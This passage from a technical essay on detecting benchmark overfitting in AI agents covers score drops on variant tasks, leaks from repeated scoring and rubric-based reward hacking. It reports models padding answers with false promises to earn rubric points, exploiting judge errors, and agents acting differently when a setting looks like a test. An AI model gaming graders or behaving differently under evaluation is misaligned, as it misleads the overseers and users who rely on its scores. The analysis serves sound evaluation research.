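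Some models lost up to 8 points, and a few families, including Phi and Mistral, scored lower at almost every model size. Many others, particularly the leading models of the time, lost little or nothing. With about 1,200 problems in each set and a score near 80%, chance alone would rarely change a model's score by more than 3 points.

If GSM1k were simply harder than GSM8K, every model's score should have dropped. This argument is good but weaker for the leading models, which scored near the top of the scale, where added difficulty lowers scores only slightly. It is fairer to compare models with similar GSM8K scores. If one model family's scores drop more than those of its peers, it may have overfit to GSM8K, however hard GSM1k is.

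Zhang and colleagues looked for memorisation by measuring the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K's own problems. Models that assigned a higher probability tended to have larger score drops, but the link was moderate, with a squared rank correlation of 0.36, and leaves most of the variation unexplained. Qin and colleagues caution that a model can assign a high probability to a text it hasn't memorised, for example because it was trained on a lot of similar text.

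Their own probe, which lets a model keep generating after its answer, gives more direct evidence. By this measure, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base leaked 80.1% of GSM8K and DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base leaked 0.8%. A designer could run the probe on every model in the comparison and check whether models with higher leak rates also have larger score drops on new problems.

A model that has memorised some problems can still have real ability. Even the models with the largest drops solved many of the new problems, so a drop doesn't mean that a model can't do arithmetic. If the two sets are equally hard, a drop of 8 points means that the public score was roughly 8 points too high.

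### Overfitting or general brittleness

Comparing an agent's score drop with a reference group's can't separate overfitting to one test from general brittleness, where an agent does badly whenever familiar details change. In Liu, Tan and colleagues' experiments, some models lost most of their score when the tools were merged, even though the tasks were invented and the models could never have trained on them. An agent like that will drop more than a less brittle reference group on any benchmark, including one it has never seen.

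To tell them apart, the designer makes the same change to public and unpublished tasks. In this invented result, the change is a new set of tool names:

| Tasks | Old names (%) | New names (%) | Agent's drop | Reference group's drop | Difference in drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 84 | 66 | 18 | 4 | 14 |
| Unpublished | 72 | 62 | 10 | 4 | 6 |

The agent loses 6 points more than the group on tasks it can't have seen, which is brittleness. The other 8 of the 14 points on the public tasks are specific to the public test and are the better estimate of overfitting to it. This estimate doesn't require the unpublished tasks to be exactly as hard as the public ones, but the new names should lower an unexposed solver's score by the same amount on both. In the example, the reference group's score drops equally on both, which supports that assumption.

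Training may have caused the brittleness too. An agent that practised in hundreds of simulated shops, all with a tool called `exchange_item`, may have overfitted to that interface without seeing the benchmark. The agent would do worse at a company whose tools have other names, whatever the cause, so the full 14-point difference matters to that company. The 8-point figure matters to someone who wants to know whether the public score is inflated compared with new tasks of the same kind.

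### Tasks made harder on purpose

Some new versions of benchmarks are meant to be harder than the original. Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *A Matter of TASTE*, built a successor to τ²-bench because leading models were passing nearly all of its tasks. They started from the tool calls, whereas most designers write a story first and then work out which calls solve it. They trained a simple statistical model to generate plausible sequences of calls, sampled 2,000 of them, grouped similar ones together, and had a language model write a task around one sequence from each group.

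To check that a task could be solved, they gave an agent the correct calls in shuffled order with some arguments missing. They then made the task harder by making the customer vaguer and less cooperative, and by adding decoys to the database, such as a fully booked flight on the route the customer wants.

Gemini-3-Flash scored between 82% and 94% in the three subject areas of the old benchmark and between 28% and 61% in those of the new one, a drop of at least 21 points in every area. Keren and colleagues conclude that high scores on existing benchmarks often reflect saturation rather than robust ability.

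However, the score drop isn't a measure of overfitting. The tool combinations, customers and databases all changed, and two of these changes were meant to make agents fail. Even an agent that had never seen τ²-bench would lose points. The check with shuffled hints shows that a task has a solution, but is little guide to how hard that solution is to find without hints.

The method's intermediate version, a plain task with full instructions and no decoys, would be more useful here. Comparing the suspect's drop with the reference group's on those plain tasks, and again after the hardening, would show at which stage the suspect fell behind. The reference group is still necessary because even the plain tasks use different sequences of tools from the old benchmark.

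### A variant that looks less like a test

The equal-loss assumption can also fail if an agent behaves differently when its surroundings look like a test. An agent that tries harder when it suspects a grader would lose points on a more realistic variant even if it had memorised nothing. The opposite can also happen, since Mastykarz reported that agents skipped error handling in folders with names like `test`. Older reference models may not react to such cues, in which case subtracting their drop won't remove the effect.

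Changing the subject or the customer can easily change these cues. A public task might have a customer called Jane Doe, an order number like 12345 and a clean database, while a carefully written variant has a plausible surname, a messy order history and a typo. To separate the effect of the cues from that of the other changes, the designer can run both the public task and the variant with and without the cues, which makes four combinations. If the drop disappears when the cues are the same in both, they probably caused it. If the drop stays the same size, the cues the designer thought of didn't cause it, though the agent may be reacting to others.

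An agent may instead try harder because it recognises a particular benchmark, such as the lamp task, from training. Its extra points then come from exposure to the public test and belong in the overfitting term of the score-drop equation. Reading the agent's reasoning for remarks about tests or graders can help show which is happening, but an agent can react to a cue without mentioning it.

### Patterns and next checks

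| Pattern of scores | Explanations it allows | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent and the reference group lose about the same, in logits | Harder variants; or everyone has trained on the originals | Add people and models that predate the test |
| The agent loses clearly more than every reference model | Overfitting, brittleness, or a reaction to test-like cues | Make the same change to unpublished tasks |
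| The agent loses more than the group on public tasks but not on unpublished ones | Overfitting to the public test; or the change made the public tasks harder for this agent | Look for old answers, rules or tool names in the failed runs |
| The agent loses more than the group on both | Brittleness, perhaps from training on one kind of interface | Change one feature at a time |
| All models lose, strong ones less, and their order stays the same | Harder variants; or overfitting that all the models share | Measure difficulty again with fresh runs |
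| Some families lose and others with the same original score don't | Exposure; or wording that suits some families better | Test whether the models can recite the originals |
| The drop appears only with difficult customers or decoys | Harder tasks | Compare with equally difficult customers and decoys on unpublished tasks |
| The drop changes with file paths, names or other incidental cues | A reaction to signs of a test | Use the same cues in both forms |
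| The interval for the difference in drops includes zero | Chance, or an effect too small to measure | Add tasks before adding runs |
| Nobody loses anything | No overfitting; or an advantage that survives the change | Reverse a rule that the agent may have memorised |
| The agent's score holds and the reference group's rises | Easier variants that hide overfitting | Calculate the difference in drops before clearing the agent |

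## Keeping the variants useful when trainers adapt

Publishing the library version of the lamp task also gives trainers new material to train agents on. They can write hundreds more settings in the same way, rename the tools at random, and train an agent on all of them. The agent will then probably lose fewer points on the next set of variants, so the test may no longer expose overfitting.

An agent that has practised with fifty sets of tool names may have really improved, by learning to read the schema before calling anything, and it would then handle a fifty-first set too. But it may have learned only the pattern the variants share, for instance that there are always four tools and the last one issues refunds. Either agent would do well on new variants of the same kind, so to tell them apart, the designer needs a kind of change that the trainer didn't use.

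### How far practice on variants carries over

After measuring how tool schemas affect scores, Liu, Tan and colleagues tried to remove the effect through training. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B on 2,000 requests, none of which repeated a test task, with either the native schema alone or a rotation of seven schemas. The rotation included all four schemas in this table.

| Schema | Before training (%) | Native practice only (points) | Practice on seven schemas (points) |
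|---|---|---|---|
| Native | 77 | +5 | +4 |
| Fully merged | 36 | +11 | +43 |
| Transaction | 28 | +2 | +34 |
| Schema discovery | 7 | +6 | +68 |

Practice on the hard schemas greatly improved the model's performance on them, while extra practice with tools in general helped little. In subject areas left out of the practice, the model kept 65% of its gain on transactions and 71% of its gain on schema discovery.

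A separate experiment held back whole kinds of change. The model learned from worked solutions under seven schema changes, and Liu, Tan and colleagues then tested it on others:

| Tested on | Change in success (points) |
|---|---|
| The changes it had practised | +14.6 |
| A stronger version of one of them | +11.2 |
| New combinations of them | +8.8 |
| New ways of organising tools into classes | +1.2 |
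| New operators | −2.4 |

A designer who tested this model only on fresh examples and new combinations would have concluded that it was 9 to 15 points more robust, but almost none of that gain remained on new kinds of changes.

The pattern was similar on existing benchmarks, where the model trained by reinforcement learning gained an average of 3.0 points under the schemas it had practised and 0.3 under the others. These figures come from a single training run, and one of the benchmarks has only 50 tasks. On τ²-bench the trained model also played the customer, so changes in the customer's behaviour may explain some of the gain there. About three-quarters of the total gain came from merged tools and schema discovery, where scores started very low on most of the benchmarks and so had more room to rise.

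Liu, Tan and colleagues conclude that training repairs performance on a schema only if that schema is in the training data, but their supplementary runs contain exceptions. Training on worked solutions that used only transactions raised success with fully merged tools from 37% to 75%, slightly more than training on mixed data that included merged tools (69%). In one reinforcement learning run, practice on transactions alone raised schema discovery from 7% to 49%, but only to about 9% when the software executed invalid calls instead of rejecting them. The model may have learned to try another form when a call is rejected, which is useful under any schema. With a slightly different training setting, the same practice raised schema discovery only to 20%.

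Zhou, Yuan and colleagues tested this kind of transfer. Their method, ToolRL-DR, borrows domain randomisation from robotics, where a robot practises in simulations with varied friction, textures and sensor noise so that real conditions are more likely to be familiar. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 4,000 requests containing 16 of the 22 disturbances in AgentRobustBench, leaving out the other six, which were all runtime failures such as timeouts.

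The resulting model passed 41% of the tests with a runtime failure, compared with 32% for a model that had practised on undisturbed requests. The gap between its score on these tests and its score on clean tasks was about 27% smaller than the other model's. It seems to have become more persistent, giving up after the error in about 240 of 1,194 tests, compared with 380 for the other model.

The nine-point advantage is less impressive given that the same model passed 37% before either kind of practice. About half of the advantage comes from avoiding the drop that undisturbed practice caused, and the other half could be due to chance.

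They also tested the effect of leaving misleading tool information out of practice. The model with undisturbed practice passed 18.8% of the tests containing such information, a model that had practised on noisy text and distracting tools passed 23.0%, and one whose practice included misleading information passed 30.3%. Practice on other kinds of change therefore produced a little over a third of the improvement that direct practice did.

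Both sets of experiments used small models, and practice on a much wider range of changes might carry over better. Whether or not it does, the designer should hold back whole kinds of change from publication. An agent that practice has made generally more adaptable will keep its score on an unpublished kind, and deserves to, while an agent that has learned only the published kinds will score lower. Fresh examples of the published kinds can't separate these two cases.

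### Matching the held-back tasks to the claim

How different the held-out tasks need to be depends on what the designer wants to claim about the agent. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) distinguishes four levels of generality and specifies what to hold out for each. It also counts how many of 33 agent benchmarks had a suitable held-out set or at least planned one.

| Level | What to hold out | In the lamp shop | Benchmarks with a suitable set |
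|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution-specific | More samples of the same sort | New orders and customers, same tools and rules | 1 of 2 |
| Task-specific | Samples from changed conditions | Exchanges after the shop has reorganised its tools | 4 of 10 |
| Domain-general | Whole tasks | Cancellations or warranty claims | 3 of 18 |
| Fully general | Whole domains | Programming or laboratory work | 0 of 3 |

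Seventeen of the 33 benchmarks had no held-out set and no stated plan for one. These counts are approximate because Kapoor and colleagues often had to guess which level a benchmark's designers intended.

One of their examples is WebArena, a benchmark with 812 tasks on copies of websites such as Reddit and GitLab. They report that the top agent, STeP, scored 35.8%, more than double the score of the best agent WebArena's designers had tested. STeP's developers had written fixed procedures for the kinds of task in the benchmark. For example, STeP opened a Reddit user's profile by adding `/user/` and the name to the web address, which works only until the site changes its addresses. Kapoor and colleagues don't blame the developers, who wanted to build procedures for tasks known in advance, but someone choosing an agent for other websites would learn little from the score.

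The lamp and library tasks support a claim at the second level, that an agent handles exchanges and refunds when the setting changes. They don't show that it can do customer service in general, and adding more libraries and hotels wouldn't help, because every variant requires the same two decisions. To support the broader claim, the designer has to hold back tasks that require different decisions.

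### What repeated scoring gives away

Information about a hidden test can leak even if no one sees its tasks. Trainers learn something from each score about which versions of the agent suit those tasks, and when they keep the best-scoring version, its score may be partly due to luck.

Suppose a team scores 20 versions of its agent once each on 400 hidden tasks, and every version would pass 70% of such tasks in the long run. The standard error of one score is √(0.70 × 0.30/400), or 2.3 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the best version will score about 74.3% by chance alone. This overestimate of 4.3 points would grow to 5.7 with 100 versions, or shrink to about 2.1 with 20 versions and 1,600 tasks.

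In practice, versions are seldom independent. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* reports that ImageNet classifiers agree with one another far more than their accuracy alone would imply, and proves that this similarity limits overfitting. If the team had changed only one line of the prompt each time, so that the 20 scores had a correlation of 0.75, the error would be half as large.

New variants of the same 400 tasks remove only some of the luck. Suppose that half of the chance variation in a score comes from how well a version happens to suit the underlying tasks, a quarter from how well it suits their wording, and a quarter from the luck of a single run. The winning version can then expect these scores:

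| Test of the winner | Expected score (%) |
|---|---|
| The score that won | 74.3 |
| The same tasks, run again | 73.2 |
| New variants of the same tasks | 72.1 |
| Entirely new tasks | 70.0 |

If the hidden set happens to contain many refund tasks and the winner is good at them, it will also do well on variants about waiving library fees. A designer who looked only at the variants would find half of the inflation in the winner's score. The score that counts should therefore come from new underlying tasks as well as new wording.

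Trainers can do more with scores than pick the highest. If 100 answer sheets for 400 yes/no questions are filled in at random, the best sheet will score about 56%. But someone who learns all 100 scores can reverse the answers on every sheet that scored below half, then take a majority vote on each question. The resulting sheet will score about 65%, even though that person knows nothing about the questions and would score about 50% on new ones. Agents' work can't usually be combined so neatly, but a trainer who keeps every prompt edit that raises the score is using the same information. Once earlier scores have influenced the agent, ordinary confidence intervals no longer apply, as *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) explains.

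One remedy is to reveal less with each answer. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes an algorithm, Thresholdout, that compares a result on the public data with the same result on hidden data. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that they are close. Otherwise, the analyst gets the hidden-data result with random noise added. The number of questions the algorithm can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the hidden set, as long as the number of times it detects overfitting grows no faster than the square of that size.

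A related result in the same paper helps explain this. If everything the trainer has learned from the hidden set fits into *k* bits, that information can lead to at most 2^*k* different agents, and the designer can limit the chance that any of them looks misleadingly good. Recording 20 exact scores out of 400 takes about 173 bits, while recording 20 answers of "improved" or "not improved" takes only 20 bits.

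Thresholdout assumes that the public and hidden tasks are samples from the same population. If the hidden tasks include a new kind of change, even an agent that has never seen the public tasks may score differently on the two sets, and the algorithm will count the difference as overfitting. The designer therefore needs two hidden sets, one for feedback that has only the kinds of change found in the public tasks, and one for the final score that includes new kinds.

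*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simpler method for competitions. The method announces a new score only if a submission beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. It also rounds each score to a multiple of that margin. With a margin of 5 points, the owner of the random answer sheets would typically see "50%" until a lucky sheet scored above 55%, and "55%" for every sheet after that, which is too little information to sort them. Blum and Hardt show that the largest error grows only with the cube root of the logarithm of the number of submissions. Under the system used by Kaggle, a company that hosts such competitions, it can grow with the square root of the number of submissions.

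That guarantee covers the worst case and is very loose for a small test. For 400 tasks and 20 submissions, their formula allows an error of about 40 points even with the best choice of margin. In practice the Ladder did much better and showed only a small bias when they deliberately attacked it. It also assumes that each team has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds it fairly robust to many submissions but possibly vulnerable to many accounts.

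Repeated scoring has often done less damage than theory allows. When Blum and Hardt reanalysed a Kaggle competition, they found little overfitting, and the Ladder's ranking hardly differed from Kaggle's. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt argues more broadly that benchmarks drove progress even though researchers put test sets online rather than locking them away as statistical practice required, because model rankings carry over to new data even though scores don't.

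This is reassuring for someone who wants to pick the best agent, but it helps less with measuring overfitting, which depends on the scores. Hardt also thinks that language models have weakened the old stability, because some have practised for a test more than others. He suggests evening out their preparation by fine-tuning every model on the same task data before comparing them. That is sensible where possible, but outside testers often can't fine-tune a commercial agent, and the result would describe the agent after extra practice, not the one on sale. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (October 2026) summarised his view as that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but "not unfixable".

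### Is secrecy worth the trouble?

Kapoor and colleagues recommend keeping held-out tasks secret, since a developer could otherwise build the answers into an agent. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this, having found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks in a study of 60 text benchmarks. It advises designers not to rely on private test sets alone.

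Akhtar and colleagues' sample contains 56 public benchmarks and only 4 private ones, far too few to show that secrecy makes no difference. They rate 29 of the 60 as highly saturated. Even if none of those 29 had been private, Fisher's exact test on the counts would give p ≈ 0.11. Their own comparison used the saturation index itself, which contains more information than a yes/no rating, but four private benchmarks are still too few. The comparison also measures only how saturated benchmarks are now, not how fast they became saturated.

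A benchmark is saturated, by their definition, when its leading models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score anyone seems able to reach. Their index compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the uncertainty in that gap:

**saturation index = exp(−(gap/standard error)²)**

A value near 1 means that the leading models' scores are close together. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, they calculate the standard error as if each benchmark had only the square root of its actual number of tasks, so 400 tasks count as 20. If the first model scores 95% and the fifth 91%, the index is 0.78, which they class as high. With all 400 tasks counted, it would be 0.007, or very low, and an ordinary test would find a significant difference between the two models. When they switched to the full count, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of the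 five bands, though the benchmarks' order changed little. The finding that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated therefore depends heavily on how tasks are counted.

The other factor they emphasise is age. The share of saturated benchmarks rises from 42.9% among those up to two years old to 54.5% among those over five, but the difference isn't statistically significant on its own. They suggest that trainers gradually optimise for a fixed format, but models have also become more capable during those years, which would produce the same trend.

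Saturation doesn't measure overfitting. Refund tasks will be saturated if every leading agent has really learned to handle refunds, and the scores will then be accurate. Scores can also be far apart, making the benchmark look sound, because one agent has memorised the answers and the others haven't. But saturated tasks can no longer separate the best agents, which is a good reason to replace them.

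Keeping tasks secret stops trainers from practising on them, as it did with the GSM1k problems before their designers used them to check scores on the public set. But trainers can still write thousands of similar tasks from a published description, and scores can still leak information about the test. Akhtar and colleagues are right that hiding the test isn't enough, though their data don't show that hiding it is useless.

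Keeping a benchmark secret also prevents outsiders from finding its faults, and they have found many of the faults in public benchmarks. A designer can have an independent reviewer solve the hidden tasks, and can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the files so that everyone can later check that the tasks didn't change. If the agent runs on its developer's servers, the tasks aren't fully hidden, because the developer receives each one as the agent works on it.

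### A release procedure

A designer can divide the tasks into four sets:

| Set | Contents | Who sees the tasks | Scores released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | Original tasks and variants of known kinds, with their scorers | Everyone | Unlimited |
| Feedback | New tasks with known kinds of change | The designer and reviewer | Rounded, and only after a clear improvement |
| Final | New tasks, some with an unpublished kind of change | The designer and reviewer | One per agent |
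| Reserve | Further tasks like those in the final set | The designer and reviewer | None until needed |

The designer should also publish the scoring rules, the run limits, the size of each set, how general the test's conclusions are meant to be, and how many times each team has received a score. For the final set, the designer need only say that some changes will be new. The reference group has to try these unpublished changes first, on computers that the designer controls.

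Kaggle already separates feedback from final results. It shows a public ranking during a competition and bases the final ranking on data it uses only once. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) compared the two rankings in over a hundred competitions to measure how much participants had adapted to the public one. A designer who publishes both the feedback scores and the final scores lets others make the same comparison.

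The designer can calculate in advance how many scores to release from the feedback set. If the designer accepts at most 3 points of score inflation and agents pass about 70% of tasks, each team can make about 6 independent submissions on a set of 400 tasks, or about 30 on a set of 1,000. The limit is higher if the submissions are similar and lower if a trainer combines the scores cleverly. When the teams reach it, the designer should replace the set.

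The designer also has reason to rotate early if a task leaks, if the leading agents become indistinguishable, or if agents start to do much better on the feedback set than on a few reserve tasks, by a wider margin than the reference group does. Akhtar and colleagues recommend writing the rules for revision and retirement when designing the benchmark. Doing so also makes it harder to keep a popular test going for too long. At each rotation, the designer publishes the old final set, including its secret change. Trainers will then practise on it, so the next final set needs another kind of change.

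The designer should build the new set with the same recipe and selection rules as before, and change only the surface features. Choosing tasks because current agents fail them would make the set harder by an unknown amount, and would favor tasks that agents failed by bad luck or because the scorer was faulty. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* also describes a proof that progress can stall after a few rounds when researchers alternate between fitting models and collecting data meant to defeat them.

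To compare scores across rotations, the designer can link each final set to the next by running the same reference models, with fixed weights, on both. Each link adds some error, so if one link is accurate to within 2 points, a chain of four is accurate only to within about 4. Running the reference models directly on the first and latest sets avoids the chain. The first set can be public by then, because models with fixed weights can't learn from it. This works until agents improve so much that the old reference models fail nearly every task the agents find challenging. The designer should add stronger reference models before then, while the old and new ones can still attempt the same tasks.

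## When the rubric itself is being exploited

Changing the domain, persona or tools doesn't change the scoring rules. The variants with the library, the curt customer and the renamed tools all use the lamp shop's rules, reworded where necessary. If those rules reward a bad habit in the shop, they reward it in every variant, so an agent with that habit keeps its score. Even testing with a held-out kind of task change won't expose the habit.

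### A padded message about the lamp

Suppose the shop still checks its database but also grades the agent's last message, with one point for each of six topics the message mentions. Two agents make the refund. One writes, "Blue is sold out, so I've refunded the red lamp on order 4471." The other writes four paragraphs that cover all six topics, falsely promise the money within an hour, and add advice about light bulbs.

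| Topic | Short message | Padded message |
|---|---|---|
| Order number | Yes | Yes |
| Stock of blue lamps | Yes | Yes |
| Refund | Yes | Yes |
| Time limit for returns | No | Yes |
| When the money will arrive | No | Yes, but wrongly |
| How to contact the shop | No | Yes |
| Score | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

In the library, the topics become details such as the loan number, the large-print copies and the waived fee, and the two agents again score 3 and 6. Making the customer angry or renaming the tools doesn't change the scores either. A designer who looked only for drops in score would therefore conclude that the second agent was better and hadn't overfitted.

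Scorers that check only the final state have the same weakness, as with the do-nothing agent in tau-bench's airline test.

### Training against a rubric

Developers do train models on rubrics like this, though usually longer ones. For tasks with no single right answer, such as giving medical advice, a person or a model writes a list of criteria for each prompt and gives each criterion a weight. The model in training writes several answers to the prompt, a judge model decides which criteria hold for each answer, and the training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the score as a weighted average:

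**score = (Σ *w* · *g* over desirable criteria + Σ |*w*| · (1 − *g*) over undesirable criteria) / Σ |*w*| over all criteria**

Here *w* is a criterion's weight, which is negative for undesirable properties, and *g* is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 otherwise. An answer therefore earns points for having desirable properties and for avoiding undesirable ones.

Suppose the shop gives each of its six topics a weight of 1 and adds a criterion for false statements with a weight of −2. The short message now scores (3 + 2)/8, or 62.5%, and the padded one scores 6/8, or 75%. The padding earned three extra points, so the penalty has to be larger than three for the short message to score higher. With a weight of −4, the short message scores 70% and the padded one 60%. The advice about light bulbs is true, so it loses no points under this criterion at any weight.

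A bad answer can get a high score for two reasons. In a scorer error, the judge misapplies a criterion, for example by accepting "refunds are usually quick" as a statement of when the money will arrive. In a rubric gap, the judge applies every criterion correctly, but none of them covers what is wrong with the answer. A better judge can fix scorer errors but not rubric gaps.

### Better judges, same rubric

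Mahmoud and colleagues measured the two problems separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. At regular checkpoints, three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers with the same rubrics. Any disagreement therefore had to come from how the judges applied the criteria.

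At each checkpoint, the training judge accepted some criteria as met that it had not accepted at the previous one. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of these that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. The most common error, about a third of the total, was accepting an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion.

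They then tested for rubric gaps by asking the three stronger models to compare the trained model's answers with the untrained model's. For the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. Since the judges were the same, the reversal must come from the criteria they used.

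On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics' balance explains this. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the rubric weight was for including something, and only 8.6% was for being correct or leaving something out. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria that the model met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and omission criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

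This explanation is plausible but untested, because they didn't train a model on rebalanced rubrics. Each setting also had only one training run. The comparison without a rubric favoured short answers too, because judges had to score conciseness and count false claims. But patients presumably want concise and accurate medical advice, so I wouldn't dismiss the result for that reason.

### Criteria the training didn't use

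*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) kept the judge the same and changed the criteria. It trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics, then scored the model's answers to HealthBench, a public set of health conversations, in two ways. The coverage score uses detailed criteria written for each conversation, much like the ones in training. The appropriateness score uses criteria that practising doctors agreed on, such as whether an emergency referral is stated clearly. Training used neither set, but only the appropriateness criteria measure something the training rubrics mostly didn't.

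Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0, averaged over three training runs. The answers also became about four times as long. The trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters in response to a message that said only "My baby has a fever", and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case. Length alone wasn't the problem, because a version trained with a lower length limit wrote answers 42% shorter and its appropriateness was still only 27.1.

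The effect did not appear in every subject. To compare subjects, the researchers scored answers on four general criteria, including addressing the main request first and leaving out material that doesn't help. They also had two judges compare pairs of answers without a rubric. The last two columns show how often each judge preferred the untrained model's answer, excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts.

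| Subject | Change on the four criteria (points) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred untrained (%) | GPT-5.6-luna preferred untrained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | 65.7 | 93.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | 1.2 | 90.3 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | 24.3 | 44.9 |
| Writing | +16.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |

In writing, the trained model improved. In dialogue, its score on the four criteria fell, but both judges leaned towards it. In science, the two judges disagreed almost completely. The trained model's science answers were more complete but less focused, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro seems to have rewarded the extra material despite the length, while GPT-5.6-luna didn't. Neither judge is obviously wrong, because a researcher surveying a field might want the longer answer, so the designer has to decide what the users need before calling a long answer a failure.

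Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the problem to missing criteria, whereas *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to the weighted sum, which lets an answer that misses the most important decision make up the points with easy extras. When the same medical criteria were grouped so that an answer earned credit only by meeting every criterion in a group, appropriateness recovered from 26.0 to 34.9. But keeping the weighted sum and adding a single criterion for answering the question and staying in scope had nearly the same effect (34.2).

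Combining that criterion with rewritten groups brought the score to 43.1, so both explanations are probably partly right. The model still scored 11 points lower than it had at the start. The added criterion also measures nearly the same thing as the doctors' criteria, so we can learn little from its success about faults that nobody has anticipated.

### Dropping criteria at random

If keeping a rubric fixed lets a model exploit it, a trainer could change the rubric at every step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) scores each prompt's answers on a random subset of its criteria and draws a new subset at the next training step. All the answers to one prompt get the same subset, so their scores remain comparable.

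They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science rubrics. Every 20 steps, they tested the models on questions and criteria not used in training. GPT-4o-mini, which was also the judge during training, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored the answers.

With the full rubric, the 8-billion-parameter model's score from the stronger judge on difficult HealthBench questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from the training judge kept rising, to 72%. A habit learned in training had carried over to new questions and new criteria, and only the stronger judge's scores revealed it. The questions were still medical, so this doesn't show that the habit would carry over to another field.

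Dropping about half of the criteria raised the average score from the stronger judge late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on HealthBench and from 50.4% to 57.4% on ResearchQA, a set of research questions. Peak scores hardly changed on HealthBench and rose about two points on ResearchQA, so most of the benefit came from a slower decline after the peak. Dropping 60% of the medical criteria gave a slightly worse result than dropping none.

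The medical gains may be due to chance, because Yang, Guo and colleagues trained the model only once in nearly every setting. The exception was the 50% setting for the medical model with 4 billion parameters, which they ran twice. The two runs averaged 26.2% and 23.1%, compared with 23.2% for the run without dropout, so only the first appears to show a gain.

Random subsets also don't help much in a test, because they won't expose an agent that has already learned to mention everything. The padded lamp message mentions all six topics, so it gets full marks on any three. Dropout can still change what a model learns during training.

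All three studies grade written answers from models with at most 32 billion parameters, and none tests an agent that calls tools. Padding an answer won't help an agent pass a database check. But many agents also write reports or messages that a judge grades with a rubric, and the same habits should raise those scores.

### Four checks to add

A designer can look for these habits without changing any tasks:

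| Check | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A different judge with the same rubric | Criteria that the usual judge misapplies | Anything the rubric leaves out |
| Held-out criteria | Faults that the public criteria ignore | Faults nobody thought of, and the judge's own errors |
| Comparing two answers without a rubric | Answers that meet the criteria but are worse overall | Faults that the judge doesn't mind, such as length |
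| Expert reading | False statements that sound right | Rare faults, since experts can't read everything |

The reference group's answers should go through the same checks, because a new judge may simply be stricter with everyone.

An ordinary accuracy test isn't enough to choose a judge. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared judges with medical experts on answers written by GPT-4 models, GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 on a 100-point measure of agreement, and the three stronger models scored 79.7 to 80.9. The gap was modest, but a model trained with GPT-4o-mini as its judge exploited many of the judge's errors. The designer should therefore check the judge on answers from the agent being tested.

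Held-out criteria are useful only if they differ from the public ones. In a small test on saved science answers, Yang, Guo and colleagues found that dropping half of the criteria at random removed only about 20% of the variation in scores, because many of the remaining criteria overlapped with the dropped ones. It is better to hold out a whole theme, such as every criterion about promises the shop can't keep.

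New criteria can be faulty too. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the training judge failed 54.0% of the untrained model's answers on the added criterion about staying in scope. A second judge reviewed a sample of those verdicts and marked about half of them as unwarranted.

Doctors don't always agree with one another either. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the average doctor scored 0.65 against other doctors' verdicts on HealthBench answers, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.62. The model was furthest behind on criteria about complex responses, where it scored 0.45 and the average doctor scored 0.57. Experts could start with the answers on which the judges or rubrics disagree most, but they should also read a random sample to learn how common the faults are.

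### Calibrating a new rubric on stored answers

A new rubric may be stricter than the old one, just as a new task may be harder. Checking the rubric takes much less work than checking the task, because the agents don't have to run again. The designer keeps the reference group's messages, tool calls and final database states, and has the same judge score them under both rubrics. Any difference in the scores must come from the rubrics or from inconsistency in the judge. Scoring some of these records twice under the old rubric shows how inconsistent the judge is.

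In this invented example, the new rubric is 6 points stricter for the reference group:

| Stored answers from | Old rubric (%) | New rubric (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference group | 70 | 64 | −6 |
| Agent | 88 | 70 | −18 |

The agent loses 12 points more than the group on the same answers, so it must have been doing something that the old rubric rewards more than the new one. The designer has to read the answers to find out what, because it might be a legitimate strength that the new rubric undervalues. If the new rubric lowers everyone's scores by about 6 points, adding 6 points to the new scores puts them on the old scale. An equivalence test can show whether two rubrics are close enough to need no correction.

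This comparison fails if the reference models have the same habit, which is quite possible because many developers train on rubrics. The designer should therefore include answers written by people.

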